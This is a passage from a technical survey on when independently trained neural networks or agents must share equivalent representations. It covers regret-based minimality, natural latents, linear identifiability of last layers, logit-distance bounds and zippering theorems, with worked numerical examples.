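The proof shows that each agent's memory is equivalent to the decision profile. By γ-minimality, the profile determines the memory state. Conversely, vanishing regret implies that A is zero, so the memory merges no pair that the evaluation could separate. By γ-completeness, it therefore merges no pair with different profiles, so the memory state determines the profile. The map φ takes each state of the second agent's memory to its profile, then to the state that the first agent assigns to that profile, but the proof does not show that φ is linear.

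### Four histories and two tests

Let γ = 0.2, so that an answer is "yes" at 0.7 or above and "no" at 0.3 or below. Four histories end in the same observation and have these probabilities on two tests:

| History | Test 1 | Test 2 | Decision profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.8 | yes, yes |
| b | 0.75 | 0.95 | yes, yes |
| c | 0.1 | 0.8 | no, yes |
| d | 0.9 | 0.1 | yes, no |

The definition of γ-completeness depends on the order of a pair. Test 1 separates (a, c), but separating (c, a) requires a test that is likely to succeed after c and unlikely to succeed after a, and neither test does this. To fix this, the evaluation must also include each test's complement, which succeeds exactly when the original fails. With the resulting four tests, every pair with different profiles has a separating test in both orders.

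The minimal memory has three states: {a, b}, {c} and {d}. One agent might store them as 1, 2 and 3, and another as three long vectors, but a table with three rows translates between them.

Suppose an agent merges a and c instead. On test 1, its average regret over these two histories is 0.44, however it bets. The general guarantee is only c(0.2)/2 ≈ 0.29, because it assumes a margin of 0.2 and the actual margin is 0.4. If the evaluation picks one of the 12 ordered pairs of distinct histories and one of the four tests at random, then A = 1/24 and, by Theorem 5, the overall regret is at least 0.012. This bound is loose, since the lowest regret such an agent can achieve is 0.11.

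An agent that distinguishes a from b can also have zero regret, but its memory isn't minimal. The three-state memory is a function of this agent's memory, but not vice versa.

Now add a history e with probabilities 0.5 on test 1 and 0.8 on test 2. After e, either bet is equally good on test 1, and the best bet on test 2 is "yes", as it is after a, b and c. One agent can therefore use the states {a, b, e}, {c} and {d}, while another uses {a, b}, {c, e} and {d}. Both have zero regret and satisfy γ-minimality, yet neither agent's memory is a function of the other's. The premise of γ-completeness fails because e's profile, "unsure, yes", differs from those of a and c, but no test requires opposite confident bets after e and a, or after e and c.

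This makes γ-completeness a demanding condition. It rules out any pair of histories whose profiles differ only because a bet's probability is far from 0.5 after one history and close to 0.5 after the other. Such pairs are common when evidence builds up gradually and moves a probability from 0.9 through 0.5 to 0.1.

The first two premises can also conflict. Suppose two histories have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 on test 1 and agree on everything else. They share a profile, so γ-minimality merges them, but their best bets differ. Merging them causes an average regret of 1/6 on that test, so the agent's regret can't vanish. The corollary doesn't apply to an evaluation that includes such a pair.

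A three-state memory also doesn't record that test 1 is more likely after a than after b. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities but the same best bets, which shows that yes-or-no bets can't in general reveal such differences. They can be revealed by having the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If that chance is 0.8, the test is the better choice after a and the lottery is the better choice after b, so an agent whose memory merges a and b can't choose correctly in both cases. If an agent has zero regret against K lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning, an observer can estimate each probability from its choices with a mean squared error of at most 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05.

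### How the loss function decides what is minimal

The distinctions a system needs depend on how it is scored. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) defines these distinctions for networks that predict a label y from an input x. The loss function and the data distribution determine which prediction has the lowest expected loss for each input. The Bayes quotient is the partition that groups inputs with the same best prediction. A representation is Bayes-sufficient if some function of it gives the best prediction for every input, and Bayes-minimal if the inputs it maps to the same value are exactly those the quotient groups together. Any two Bayes-minimal representations are therefore losslessly equivalent.

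A classical sufficient statistic preserves information about an unknown parameter, whereas here the distribution is fixed and the loss determines what must be preserved. For example, y = 1 might have probability 0.55 for one input and 0.95 for another. If the loss only counts mistakes, the best prediction for both is 1, and a minimal representation merges them. Log loss scores predicted probabilities, so the best predictions are 0.55 and 0.95, and the representation must keep the inputs apart. Squared error requires only the mean of y, and two different distributions can have the same mean when y is not limited to 0 and 1.

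The quotient is well defined only if each input has a single best prediction. Sevetlidis gives an example in which predictions A and B are tied for best on one input, and only A is best on another. A representation may merge these inputs, since A is a best prediction for both. The history e caused trouble for the same reason. Both bets on test 1 were tied for best after e, so an agent could merge e with either neighbour.

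Language models learn to predict the next token under log loss, so their quotient puts prompts in the same class when they have exactly the same next-token probabilities. The map from prompts to a transformer's last-token vector is almost surely injective, so the vector keeps far more distinctions than the quotient does. If two different prompts share a decision profile, the vector still separates them and so is not γ-minimal.

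Corollary 5 can therefore apply only to a coarser function of a transformer's activations that discards everything not needed for the bets. That function is equivalent to the decision profile, which anyone could compile from a perfect agent's confident bets without looking at its activations. Nayebi presents the corollary as a reason why systems with broad abilities, including networks and brains, often have similar representations that map reversibly onto each other. Without minimality, low regret guarantees only that the two representations have a function in common.

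### How close trained networks come to minimality

Sevetlidis tested how much unneeded detail networks keep, using artificial data with a known quotient. Each example had a hidden sign, plus or minus, and a hidden level from 1 to 5. With a plus sign, the probability that y = 1 rose with the level from 0.55 to 0.95, and with a minus sign it fell from 0.45 to 0.05. The sign alone determines the more likely label, so the quotient for counting mistakes has two groups. The quotient for log loss has ten, one for each combination of sign and level. A representation that keeps only the sign has the best possible accuracy, but its log loss is 0.81 bits per example, compared with 0.73 for one that keeps all ten combinations distinct.

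The networks had to learn from noisy continuous inputs in which the sign was easier to detect than the level. After training, Sevetlidis froze each network and trained a classifier on its activations to recover the level, which guessing would get right 20% of the time:

| Training target | Narrow layer | Wide layer |
|---|---|---|
| More likely label | 20% | 31% |
| Probability of the label | 28% | 48% |

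The sign was almost perfectly recoverable in all four cases. The narrow network trained on labels looks close to minimal, although a classifier's failure to recover information doesn't prove that the information is absent. The wide network trained on the same labels kept some information about the level that its task didn't require.

A second experiment used photographs of 277 species from 40 biological families. Sevetlidis started from a network pretrained on other images and trained it to recognise families. A linear classifier could then identify the species 43% of the time from a layer of 512 units and 32% from a layer of 64. Before the family training, the figure was 46%, so most of the species information in the wide layer may have come from pretraining. In both experiments, narrowing the layer removed unneeded detail that training on a coarse task had left in place.

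### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, avoid assuming that both systems are minimal. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have probabilistic models of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, and agree exactly on the probability of every outcome. Each model explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that neither agent observes directly. Call these Λ_A and Λ_B. Two conditions matter:

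- *Mediation.* X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent, so it accounts for everything they have in common.
- *Redundancy.* Each observation on its own determines the latent.

A latent that meets both conditions is natural. For example, if u, v and w are independent fair bits, with X₁ = (u, v) and X₂ = (u, w), then u is a natural latent. The pair (u, v) also mediates, but it is not redundant because X₂ doesn't determine v, while a constant is redundant but doesn't mediate. Wentworth and Lorell give the temperature of a gas in equilibrium as a physical example. The temperature can be estimated precisely from any one region, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated regions are approximately independent.

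The translation theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate. Under that assumption, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

For one direction, suppose Λ_A is natural. By redundancy, Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Given Λ_B, the observations are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent. They are also equal, and a variable can be independent of its own copy only if it is constant, so fixing Λ_B also fixes Λ_A.

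For the other direction, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. He could also use X₂. If Λ_A must be a function of his latent in both cases, it must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, so it satisfies redundancy.

Bob's latent need not be minimal. If he uses (u, v), Alice's u is still a function of it. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they are losslessly equivalent. A natural latent is the smallest mediator because every other mediator determines it, so the redundancy condition removes the need to assume minimality separately.

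### Errors in the natural latent conditions

The theorem also has an approximate form. Suppose X₁ and X₂ share at most ε_med bits of mutual information given Λ_B, and each observation leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ_A. Then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, but it also follows from two inequalities:

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ I(Λ_A; X₁ | Λ_B) + ε_red ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_B) + 2ε_red.

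The first holds because knowing X₁ leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ_A. The second holds because X₂ nearly determines Λ_A, so Λ_A shares at most ε_red more bits with X₁ than X₂ does.

In their numerical example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med = 0. They usually have the same majority result, and seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority result. The theorem therefore guarantees that knowing the bias leaves an average of at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

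The errors matter because exact natural latents are rare. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"*, a post from June 2026, gives a simple case. X₁ is a fair bit and X₂ is a copy of it, except that 1% of the time an independent fair bit replaces the copy. The two still have 0.955 bits of mutual information. But any value of X₁ can now occur with any value of X₂, so only a constant can be a function of each. Their meet in Shannon's lattice is therefore constant, and no exact natural latent exists.

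*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (July 2026) calculates how small the mediation and redundancy errors can be for two normally distributed observations. It measures redundancy error as I(Λ; X₂ | X₁), the information about the latent that X₂ adds to X₁, and likewise with the observations swapped. If the latent mediates exactly, the smallest possible redundancy error approaches half a bit per observation as the correlation between the observations approaches 1. It drops to zero only when the observations are identical. Allowing some mediation error lowers this minimum, but with nearly identical observations the larger of the two errors still can't fall below about a fifth of a bit. These limits also apply to Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, because H(Λ|X₁) is never smaller than I(Λ; X₂ | X₁).

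### When predictions agree only approximately

The bound in bits allows for errors in mediation and redundancy but still requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions, which separately trained networks don't do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, which Wentworth posted in 2024, shows that relaxing this requirement can make the guarantee fail completely.

Let X₁ be a random string of a million bits sent through a channel, and let X₂ be the million bits that come out. The channel either works perfectly, so that X₂ = X₁, or is broken, so that X₂ is random bits unrelated to X₁. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel being broken, while Bob assigns that probability to it working.

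For Alice, X₁ is almost a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and X₂ determines it unless the channel is broken, which is unlikely. For Bob, a constant is almost a natural latent, since he expects the strings to have nothing in common. The error in each case is about a million times 2⁻⁵⁰, or a billionth of a bit. Yet Alice's latent carries a million bits about the observations, while Bob's carries none.

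The post measures the difference between their predictions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of bits of evidence that an observation drawn from one distribution gives for that distribution over the other. The divergence is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with the million bits in each string. If the string is longer and the probability is smaller than 2⁻⁵⁰, the gap between the latents can grow exponentially with the divergence while the errors shrink towards zero. So there is no general bound on the gap between two approximately natural latents that depends only on their errors and the divergence.

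But 50 bits is also enough evidence to overturn a confident belief, and the post acknowledges that the two distributions are intuitively very different. Alice would give odds of about 2⁵⁰ to 1 that the strings match, and Bob would give similar odds that they don't. In Nayebi's setting, they would make opposite bets on a single test of whether the strings match, with almost the largest possible margin. So the example rules out this divergence as a measure of agreement, but leaves open whether a stricter measure would restore the guarantee.

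The post also considers restricting which natural latents the agents may use. One standard construction resamples each observation from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, latents built this way still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent implies about the strings. An addition to the post proves a general bound for this construction, but the bound weakens as the number of observations grows.

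## When the map between representations must be linear

The theorems so far guarantee that two systems keep the same distinctions, but the map between their representations could still be a lookup table. If two networks produce identical outputs, the map between their last layers before the output must be linear, because each network applies a single matrix multiplication to that layer. Earlier hidden layers feed into nonlinear functions, so they need separate theorems with stronger assumptions.

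### Identical outputs and the last layer

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study models that give an output y the probability

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. The embedding f(x) is a vector of n numbers that the network computes from the input x. The unembedding g(y) is a vector of the same length that belongs to the output y, and the dot product f(x)·g(y) is the logit of y. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the text so far, f(x) is the final vector at the last token, and g(y) is the row of the output matrix for the token y. The family also includes BERT and many image classifiers.

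Suppose two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), give the same probabilities for every input and output.

1. Choose a reference output y₀. Dividing p(y|x) by p(y₀|x) cancels the sum, and the logarithm of this ratio is (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x). The two models have the same ratios, so (g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = (g′(y) − g′(y₀))·f′(x).
2. Repeat this for n other outputs, and make the n difference vectors the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. The n equations then become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
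3. If L is invertible, then f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. If L′ is invertible too, so is A.

Neither L nor L′ depends on the input, so the same matrix A works for all inputs. Identifiability means that a model's outputs determine its representation up to a stated class of maps, here the invertible linear maps.

The proof relies on a diversity condition, that some choice of outputs makes L and L′ invertible. The differences between unembeddings must therefore span all n dimensions, which takes at least n + 1 outputs. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, so it has more than enough outputs, but a classifier with ten classes and a last layer of 512 units has too few.

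For example, let n = 2 and let the outputs be "cat", "dog" and "fox". The first model's unembeddings are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second's are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 0). With "cat" as the reference, the differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, and (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the second. If both models give the same probabilities, then

f₁ = f′₁ + f′₂ and f₂ = f′₁ − f′₂.

This is the same sum-and-difference matrix that translated between the two small networks at the start. If an input gives the three outputs probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, the log ratios are ln 2 and ln 4. The first model's embedding must be (0.69, 1.39), and the second's must be (1.04, −0.35).

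Without "fox", only the first equation would remain. The difference f′₁ − f′₂ could then be any function of the input without affecting the outputs, so the two embeddings might not even be losslessly equivalent.

The result applies only to the embedding that the output matrix multiplies, not to earlier layers. The networks that compute f and f′ may have different depths and architectures.

### Reading the last layer from the output

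The log ratios in the proof are linear functions of the embedding, so the embedding can be recovered up to a linear map from enough output probabilities. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses this to compress a language model's output. If the model's final vector has n numbers, n log ratios determine it up to an n × n matrix, provided that this matrix has full rank. The final vector and the next-token probabilities then contain the same information.

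The choice of tokens matters in practice because some tokens have nearly linearly dependent unembeddings. Nazir and colleagues got better results from n + 100 randomly chosen tokens than from the first n. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that about 4,600 log-probabilities can replace the full set of 100,277.

They then trained a second network to reconstruct hidden prompts from these compressed outputs over many generation steps. For Llama 2 Chat, this network recovered 51% of held-out prompts exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method.

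### Close outputs, unrelated embeddings

Separately trained networks almost never have identical outputs. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the natural measure of how close their outputs are, because training on log loss reduces the KL divergence between the data and the model. But *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have arbitrarily small KL divergence while their embeddings are far from linearly related.

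Their construction permutes clusters of embeddings. A small version has four equally common classes and two dimensions. All inputs in a class share the embedding listed below, and the unembedding for that class is this embedding multiplied by a number ρ.

| Class | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| b | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| c | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| d | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

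For any input, the correct class has a logit of ρ, the two neighbouring classes have logits of 0, and the opposite class has a logit of −ρ. Both models therefore give the correct class the same probability, 1/(1 + e^−ρ)², which is 0.91 when ρ = 3 and 0.9999 when ρ = 10. They differ only in the probabilities they give the incorrect classes. For an input in class a, the least likely class is c in Model 1 and b in Model 2.

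The KL divergence between the models falls from 0.19 bits at ρ = 3 to 0.0007 bits at ρ = 10, but the embeddings don't change. Classes a and c have opposite embeddings in Model 1, so any linear map sends them to opposite vectors, but their embeddings in Model 2 are at right angles. The best linear map from one model's embeddings to the other's explains only half of their variance, however large ρ is.

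A table with four rows can still translate between the two representations without losing information, but the translation is no longer guaranteed to be linear.

KL divergence weights the difference in log-probability for each output by that output's probability, so disagreements about very unlikely outputs hardly affect it. But the embedding depends as much on the log ratios of unlikely outputs as on those of likely ones.

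Nielsen and colleagues simulated a more extreme case. They measured linear similarity with canonical correlation analysis, which finds pairs of linear readouts, one from each representation, that correlate as strongly as possible. The mean correlation over all pairs is 1 when an invertible linear map relates the representations, and 0.5 in the four-class example. In the simulation, increasing the length of the unembeddings from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean correlation stayed at about 0.001.

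If every input in a dataset has only one correct label, two models can both reach a loss as close to zero as desired even when no linear map relates their embeddings. Low loss on such data therefore doesn't show that the models' last layers are linearly equivalent.

A similar permutation appeared in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Nielsen and colleagues gave these networks two-dimensional embeddings to make the clusters easy to plot. The "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one network and between "automobile" and "horse" in another. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

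This pair shows that ordinary training can arrange the same classes in different orders. It does not test the limit in the theorem, because the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, almost as large as their losses. Wider layers may also behave differently, since two dimensions leave few ways to arrange ten clusters.

### Distances that do control the embeddings

Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between two models' output distributions that bounds how dissimilar their representations can be. They divide each output's log-probability by the standard deviation, across inputs, of the log ratio between its probability and that of a reference output. They then calculate how much the difference between the two models' scaled values varies across inputs. The distance combines the largest of these variations with similar terms for variation across outputs and small terms for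 differences in scale.

If this distance is at most ε, then their measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2nε, where n is the number of dimensions. The dissimilarity is zero when, after a change of basis determined by the unembeddings, the two networks' embeddings differ only by a rotation and a rescaling of each dimension, and likewise for the unembeddings. A dissimilarity of 1 means no correlation, so the bound is useful only if ε is below 1/(2n). This threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions, but about 0.0001 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. The CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55, so the bound gives no guarantee for it.

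Networks trained on a simpler task came closer. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, to classify points in a plane by their angle. Among networks with over 90% accuracy, the wider ones had closer output distributions by this distance and more similar representations. Closer distributions were associated with more similar representations even where the distances were too large for the bound to apply.

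A simpler distance appears in a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. Let u(x) be the vector of all the logits for input x, shifted so that they sum to zero. The squared logit distance is

d² = E‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²,

where E is the average over inputs. In the four-class example, the logits for an input in class a are (ρ, 0, −ρ, 0) in Model 1 and (ρ, −ρ, 0, 0) in Model 2. The logit distance is therefore √2·ρ, which grows as the KL divergence shrinks.

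The follow-up proves that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(nμ).

Here μ is the n-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's logits. The logits vary in only n dimensions, and μ is their variance in the direction where they vary least. In the example, d² = 2ρ², n = 2 and μ = ρ², so the bound guarantees only that the correlation is at least 0. If d² were 0.2ρ², the lower bound would be 0.9.

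The paper also asks when a small KL divergence makes the logit distance small. If both models give every output a probability of at least τ, where τ is below 1/3, then

d² ≤ (4 (ln τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/128,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 70 million. The bound therefore holds in principle but guarantees almost nothing for a real language model. No bound can improve the dependence on τ by more than logarithmic factors.

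This difference matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained students on either KL divergence or squared logit distance:

| Data | Student's training loss | Accuracy on labels | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 7 classes | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Synthetic, 7 classes | Squared logit distance | 99.9% | 0.999 |
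| CIFAR-100 photographs | KL divergence | 48% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Squared logit distance | 49% | 0.76 |
| Bird images, 33 classes | KL divergence | 93% | 0.42 |
| Bird images, 33 classes | Squared logit distance | 92% | 0.99 |

The bird teacher had also learned to recognise attributes such as crest colour, and a linear classifier could identify these from its embeddings 92% of the time. The two students had almost the same accuracy on labels, but a linear classifier's accuracy on attributes was 72% for the student trained on logit distance and 6% for the one trained on KL divergence, compared with 3% for guessing.

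On the synthetic and bird data, however, the students trained on logits also had a lower KL divergence from the teacher. The experiment compares two training methods and doesn't isolate the effect of logit distance at a fixed KL divergence. Matching the logits of unlikely outputs could also make a student copy noise if the teacher's values for them are meaningless.

### Intermediate layers and distance-preserving decoders

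The layers before the last one affect the output through nonlinear functions, so the cancellation of log ratios doesn't constrain them. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) address these layers by restricting how the rest of the network may distort distances. They call a representation statistically identifiable if every optimal training run produces it, up to a simple class of maps, and structurally identifiable if it also recovers the hidden quantities that generated the data, such as an object's position and size.

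A network can be split into an encoder f, which produces an intermediate representation, and a decoder g, which turns that representation into the output. If two trained networks compute the same function, then g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)) for every input x. If both decoders also preserve all distances, the distance between f(x) and f(y) equals the distance between the outputs for x and y, and so does the distance between f′(x) and f′(y). Two sets of points with the same pairwise distances differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift, so these operations map one network's representations onto the other's. Nelson and colleagues call such a map rigid.

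Their theorem allows some distortion. If the decoder locally stretches or shrinks distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, a rigid map relates the two representations with an error of at most a constant times √(2L + L²). This bound falls slowly as L decreases, since reducing L from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the square root only from 0.46 to 0.14.

The condition excludes many of the linear re-encodings that the next layer could compensate for. If a re-encoding stretches some directions much more than others, the decoder that undoes it must distort distances. The condition also fails for a decoder that merges inputs, as a classifier does when it discards differences within a class. Nelson and colleagues note that the condition is hard to test, though common regularisation methods make networks more likely to meet it.

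If the representation's components are independent and not normally distributed, independent component analysis (ICA) can remove most of the remaining ambiguity. ICA finds the axes along which the data look least like a normal distribution. These axes are nearly the same in both representations, so only their order and signs remain uncertain. In one pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images, the best rigid map had a lower error than the best permutation, and ICA achieved 59% of that reduction. A general linear map had a third of the rigid map's error, so the representations matched only approximately up to rotation.

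Structural identifiability also links two networks. If each recovers the same hidden quantities up to a rotation, their representations are related by a rotation. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves a result of this kind for LeJEPA, which trains a network to give similar representations to related views of a scene and pushes the overall distribution of representations towards a standard normal.

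Suppose the hidden quantities are independent and normally distributed, and each has a correlation of 0.9 between the two views. Klindt and colleagues split each unit's dependence on these quantities into linear, quadratic and higher-degree parts. A linear part has a correlation of 0.9 between views, a quadratic part 0.9² = 0.81, and a cubic part 0.9³ = 0.73. Any nonlinear part reduces the agreement between views, so the best representation is linear. Because the representation must also be normally distributed, it is a rotation or reflection of the hidden quantities.

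They also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent quantities that change by a predictable part plus independent noise, only those with normally distributed quantities give this guarantee. Both results assume that the representation has as many dimensions as there are hidden quantities. ICA can't remove the remaining rotation, because rotating independent normal variables of equal variance doesn't change their distribution.

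### From affine maps to matching units

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) give conditions under which even individual hidden units must match. Their theorems concern preactivations, the numbers a layer computes before applying its nonlinear function. Two networks, A and B, are weakly aligned at a layer if an injective affine map takes A's preactivations to B's. They are strongly aligned if this map pairs each unit of A with a unit of B that computes the same quantity. If the nonlinear function is ReLU, the paired quantities may differ by a rescaling.

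Weak alignment at two consecutive layers can imply strong alignment at the first, even though weak alignment at a single layer does not. Suppose two units in A have preactivations (z₁, z₂), and two in B have (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂). After ReLU, A's activations bend along the lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0, and B's bend along z₁ = −z₂ and z₁ = z₂. The next layer takes weighted sums of these activations, so its preactivations bend along the same lines. No injective affine map can remove a bend or move it to a different set of inputs, so A and B can't also be weakly aligned at the next layer.

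If the two networks are weakly aligned at both layers, their bends must coincide. Wherever a unit in A crosses zero, some unit in B must cross zero too. Two affine functions with the same zero set are multiples of each other, so B's unit is a multiple of A's.

The argument applies only to used axes. A ReLU unit's axis is used if inputs fall on both sides of its zero line and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. The argument also requires that no other unit bends along the same line. Units that are positive on all inputs don't qualify, which agrees with the earlier finding that a network can mix such units freely.

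The weak–strong theorem turns this into a bound. Let d be the number of units in A's layer. Let m(ε) be the smallest number of used axes in that layer with which any network of the given architecture can reach a loss of ε. If A's loss is at most ε, then

fraction of A's units matched ≥ m(ε)/d.

If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 600 used axes, at least 60% of A's units have a match in B. If the task requires only 50, the guarantee falls to 5%. Yamins and Nayebi treat m(ε) as a measure of task difficulty, so the guaranteed share of matched units is larger for harder tasks.

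For networks that are only approximately aligned, the bound is lower by a term that depends on the alignment errors at the two layers. The proof shows that this term goes to zero as both errors do. But the term includes a constant that Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate, so we can't tell from the theorem how small the errors must be in a particular network.

### Working backwards from the last layer

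The weak–strong theorem assumes that affine maps already relate the layers. Another theorem shows that weak alignment at one late layer implies strong alignment at the layers before it. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering, after a pattern in trained image networks, whose representations are more linearly similar before each nonlinear function than after it.

Suppose an affine map relates the two networks at a late layer. After applying the map, both networks compute the same function of the input. Each writes this function as

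b + Σ vⱼ φ(gⱼ(x)),

where φ is the nonlinear function, gⱼ(x) is the preactivation of unit j in the layer before, and vⱼ is its vector of outgoing weights. If there is only one way to write the function in this form, apart from reordering and rescaling the units, the two networks must have the same gⱼ. They are then strongly aligned at that earlier layer. Strong alignment includes weak alignment, so the argument can repeat one layer further back.

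Some functions can be written in several ways. For example, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so a pair of units can pass its input through unchanged, adding a layer that does nothing. The theorem therefore requires each layer to be minimal, meaning that every unit has its own detectable effect and no group of units cancels down to an affine function. For ReLU, the proof identifies units by their bends. Softplus, the smooth function log(1 + eᵗ), has no bends, so the proof extends it to complex numbers and identifies units by the points where the logarithm is undefined. Yamins and Nayebi prove that any remaining exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights.

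The approximate version shows how errors grow on the way back. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the affine map at the late layer, and let Lₖ limit how much the error can grow when going back through layer k. For a layer of d units, the fraction that match with a score of at least θ, where 1 is a perfect match, is at least

1 − e² × (product of the Lₖ²)/((1 − θ)²d).

Suppose d = 1,000, θ = 0.9, and each Lₖ is 3. Five layers back, the product is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, so the bound is uninformative unless e is below 0.013. For deep networks, the theorem is useful only if the alignment at the end is very accurate or the layers hardly amplify errors.

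Yamins and Nayebi find that in transformers, weak alignment can spread back through the residual stream without making its individual coordinates match. The stream has no privileged basis, so two transformers may use rotated versions of it. Strong alignment applies instead to attention heads, up to changes of code within each head, and to the hidden units of the MLP blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. Comparing residual coordinates one by one could therefore miss units that match elsewhere in the network.

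### How far the premises hold

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similar representations in networks and brains are probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. They present the theorems as going beyond Nayebi's Corollary 5, which gives an invertible map between minimal agents without specifying its form. But the corollary's premises don't imply that the map is linear. The zippering theorem assumes an affine map at the late layer and derives affine maps at earlier layers from it.

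The two results also use different kinds of minimality. Corollary 5 requires a memory to merge all histories that call for the same confident bets. Zippering requires a layer to have no redundant units, but allows it to keep information the task doesn't need. A language model's final vector can therefore meet the second requirement even though it violates the first.

Whether trained networks come close to the second kind of minimality is unknown. Replacing a unit with two copies that divide its outgoing weight between them leaves the network's outputs unchanged but makes the layer redundant. Yamins and Nayebi expect m(ε)/d to be moderate or high in many real networks, partly because larger language models trained on more data keep improving. This evidence is indirect because it shows that training uses extra capacity, whereas m(ε) is the minimum over all networks of that architecture, including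 ones that training would never find. Yamins and Nayebi propose measuring m(ε) by narrowing layers and removing units.

The exact weak–strong theorem also assumes that the preactivations fill a continuous region, because a bend is not defined on isolated points. A language model produces only finitely many preactivation vectors on a finite set of prompts, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to a comparison that uses only those prompts.

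Genericity is the premise that the weights avoid the exceptional set where zippering fails. Random initial weights almost surely avoid this set, but training does not draw weights at random, and Yamins and Nayebi leave the effect of training to future work. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that training preserves injectivity, and their argument might also work for softplus networks, which are analytic. Trained weights would then never fall exactly on the exceptional set. They could still come close to it, where the factors Lₖ may be so large that the approximate bound is useless.

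The premise that the two networks are aligned at the late layer is the hardest to justify from performance alone. If the networks have identical output probabilities, their centred logits are also identical, so zippering can start there. But zippering may have no aligned layer to start from if the outputs are only close in KL divergence. In the four-class example, the best affine map between the two models' logits has a root-mean-square error of ρ, which grows without limit as both models approach perfect predictions.

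## Measuring approximate equivalence with mutual information

Separately trained networks rarely preserve exactly the same distinctions, so comparing them requires measuring how much of the information in each representation is missing from the other. Conditional entropy measures this in bits. It doesn't assume any particular form for the map between the two representations, so its value is the same whether translating between them takes a rotation or a lookup table.

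### Shortfalls in the two directions

Let M₁ and M₂ be discrete representations with finite entropy. From the definition of mutual information,

H(M₁|M₂) = H(M₁) − I(M₁;M₂) and H(M₂|M₁) = H(M₂) − I(M₁;M₂).

The conditional entropy H(M₁|M₂) is the number of bits about M₁ that are missing from M₂, and H(M₂|M₁) is the reverse. The two representations are losslessly equivalent only if both quantities are zero, which happens exactly when I(M₁;M₂) = H(M₁) = H(M₂).

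Suppose M₁ groups eight equally likely inputs as {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8}, and M₂ groups them as {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6,7}, {8}. Then H(M₁) is 2 bits and H(M₂) is about 1.91 bits. Someone who knows both values can tell apart five groups, {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7} and {8}, so the joint entropy is 2.25 bits. The mutual information is therefore 2 + 1.91 − 2.25, or about 1.66 bits.

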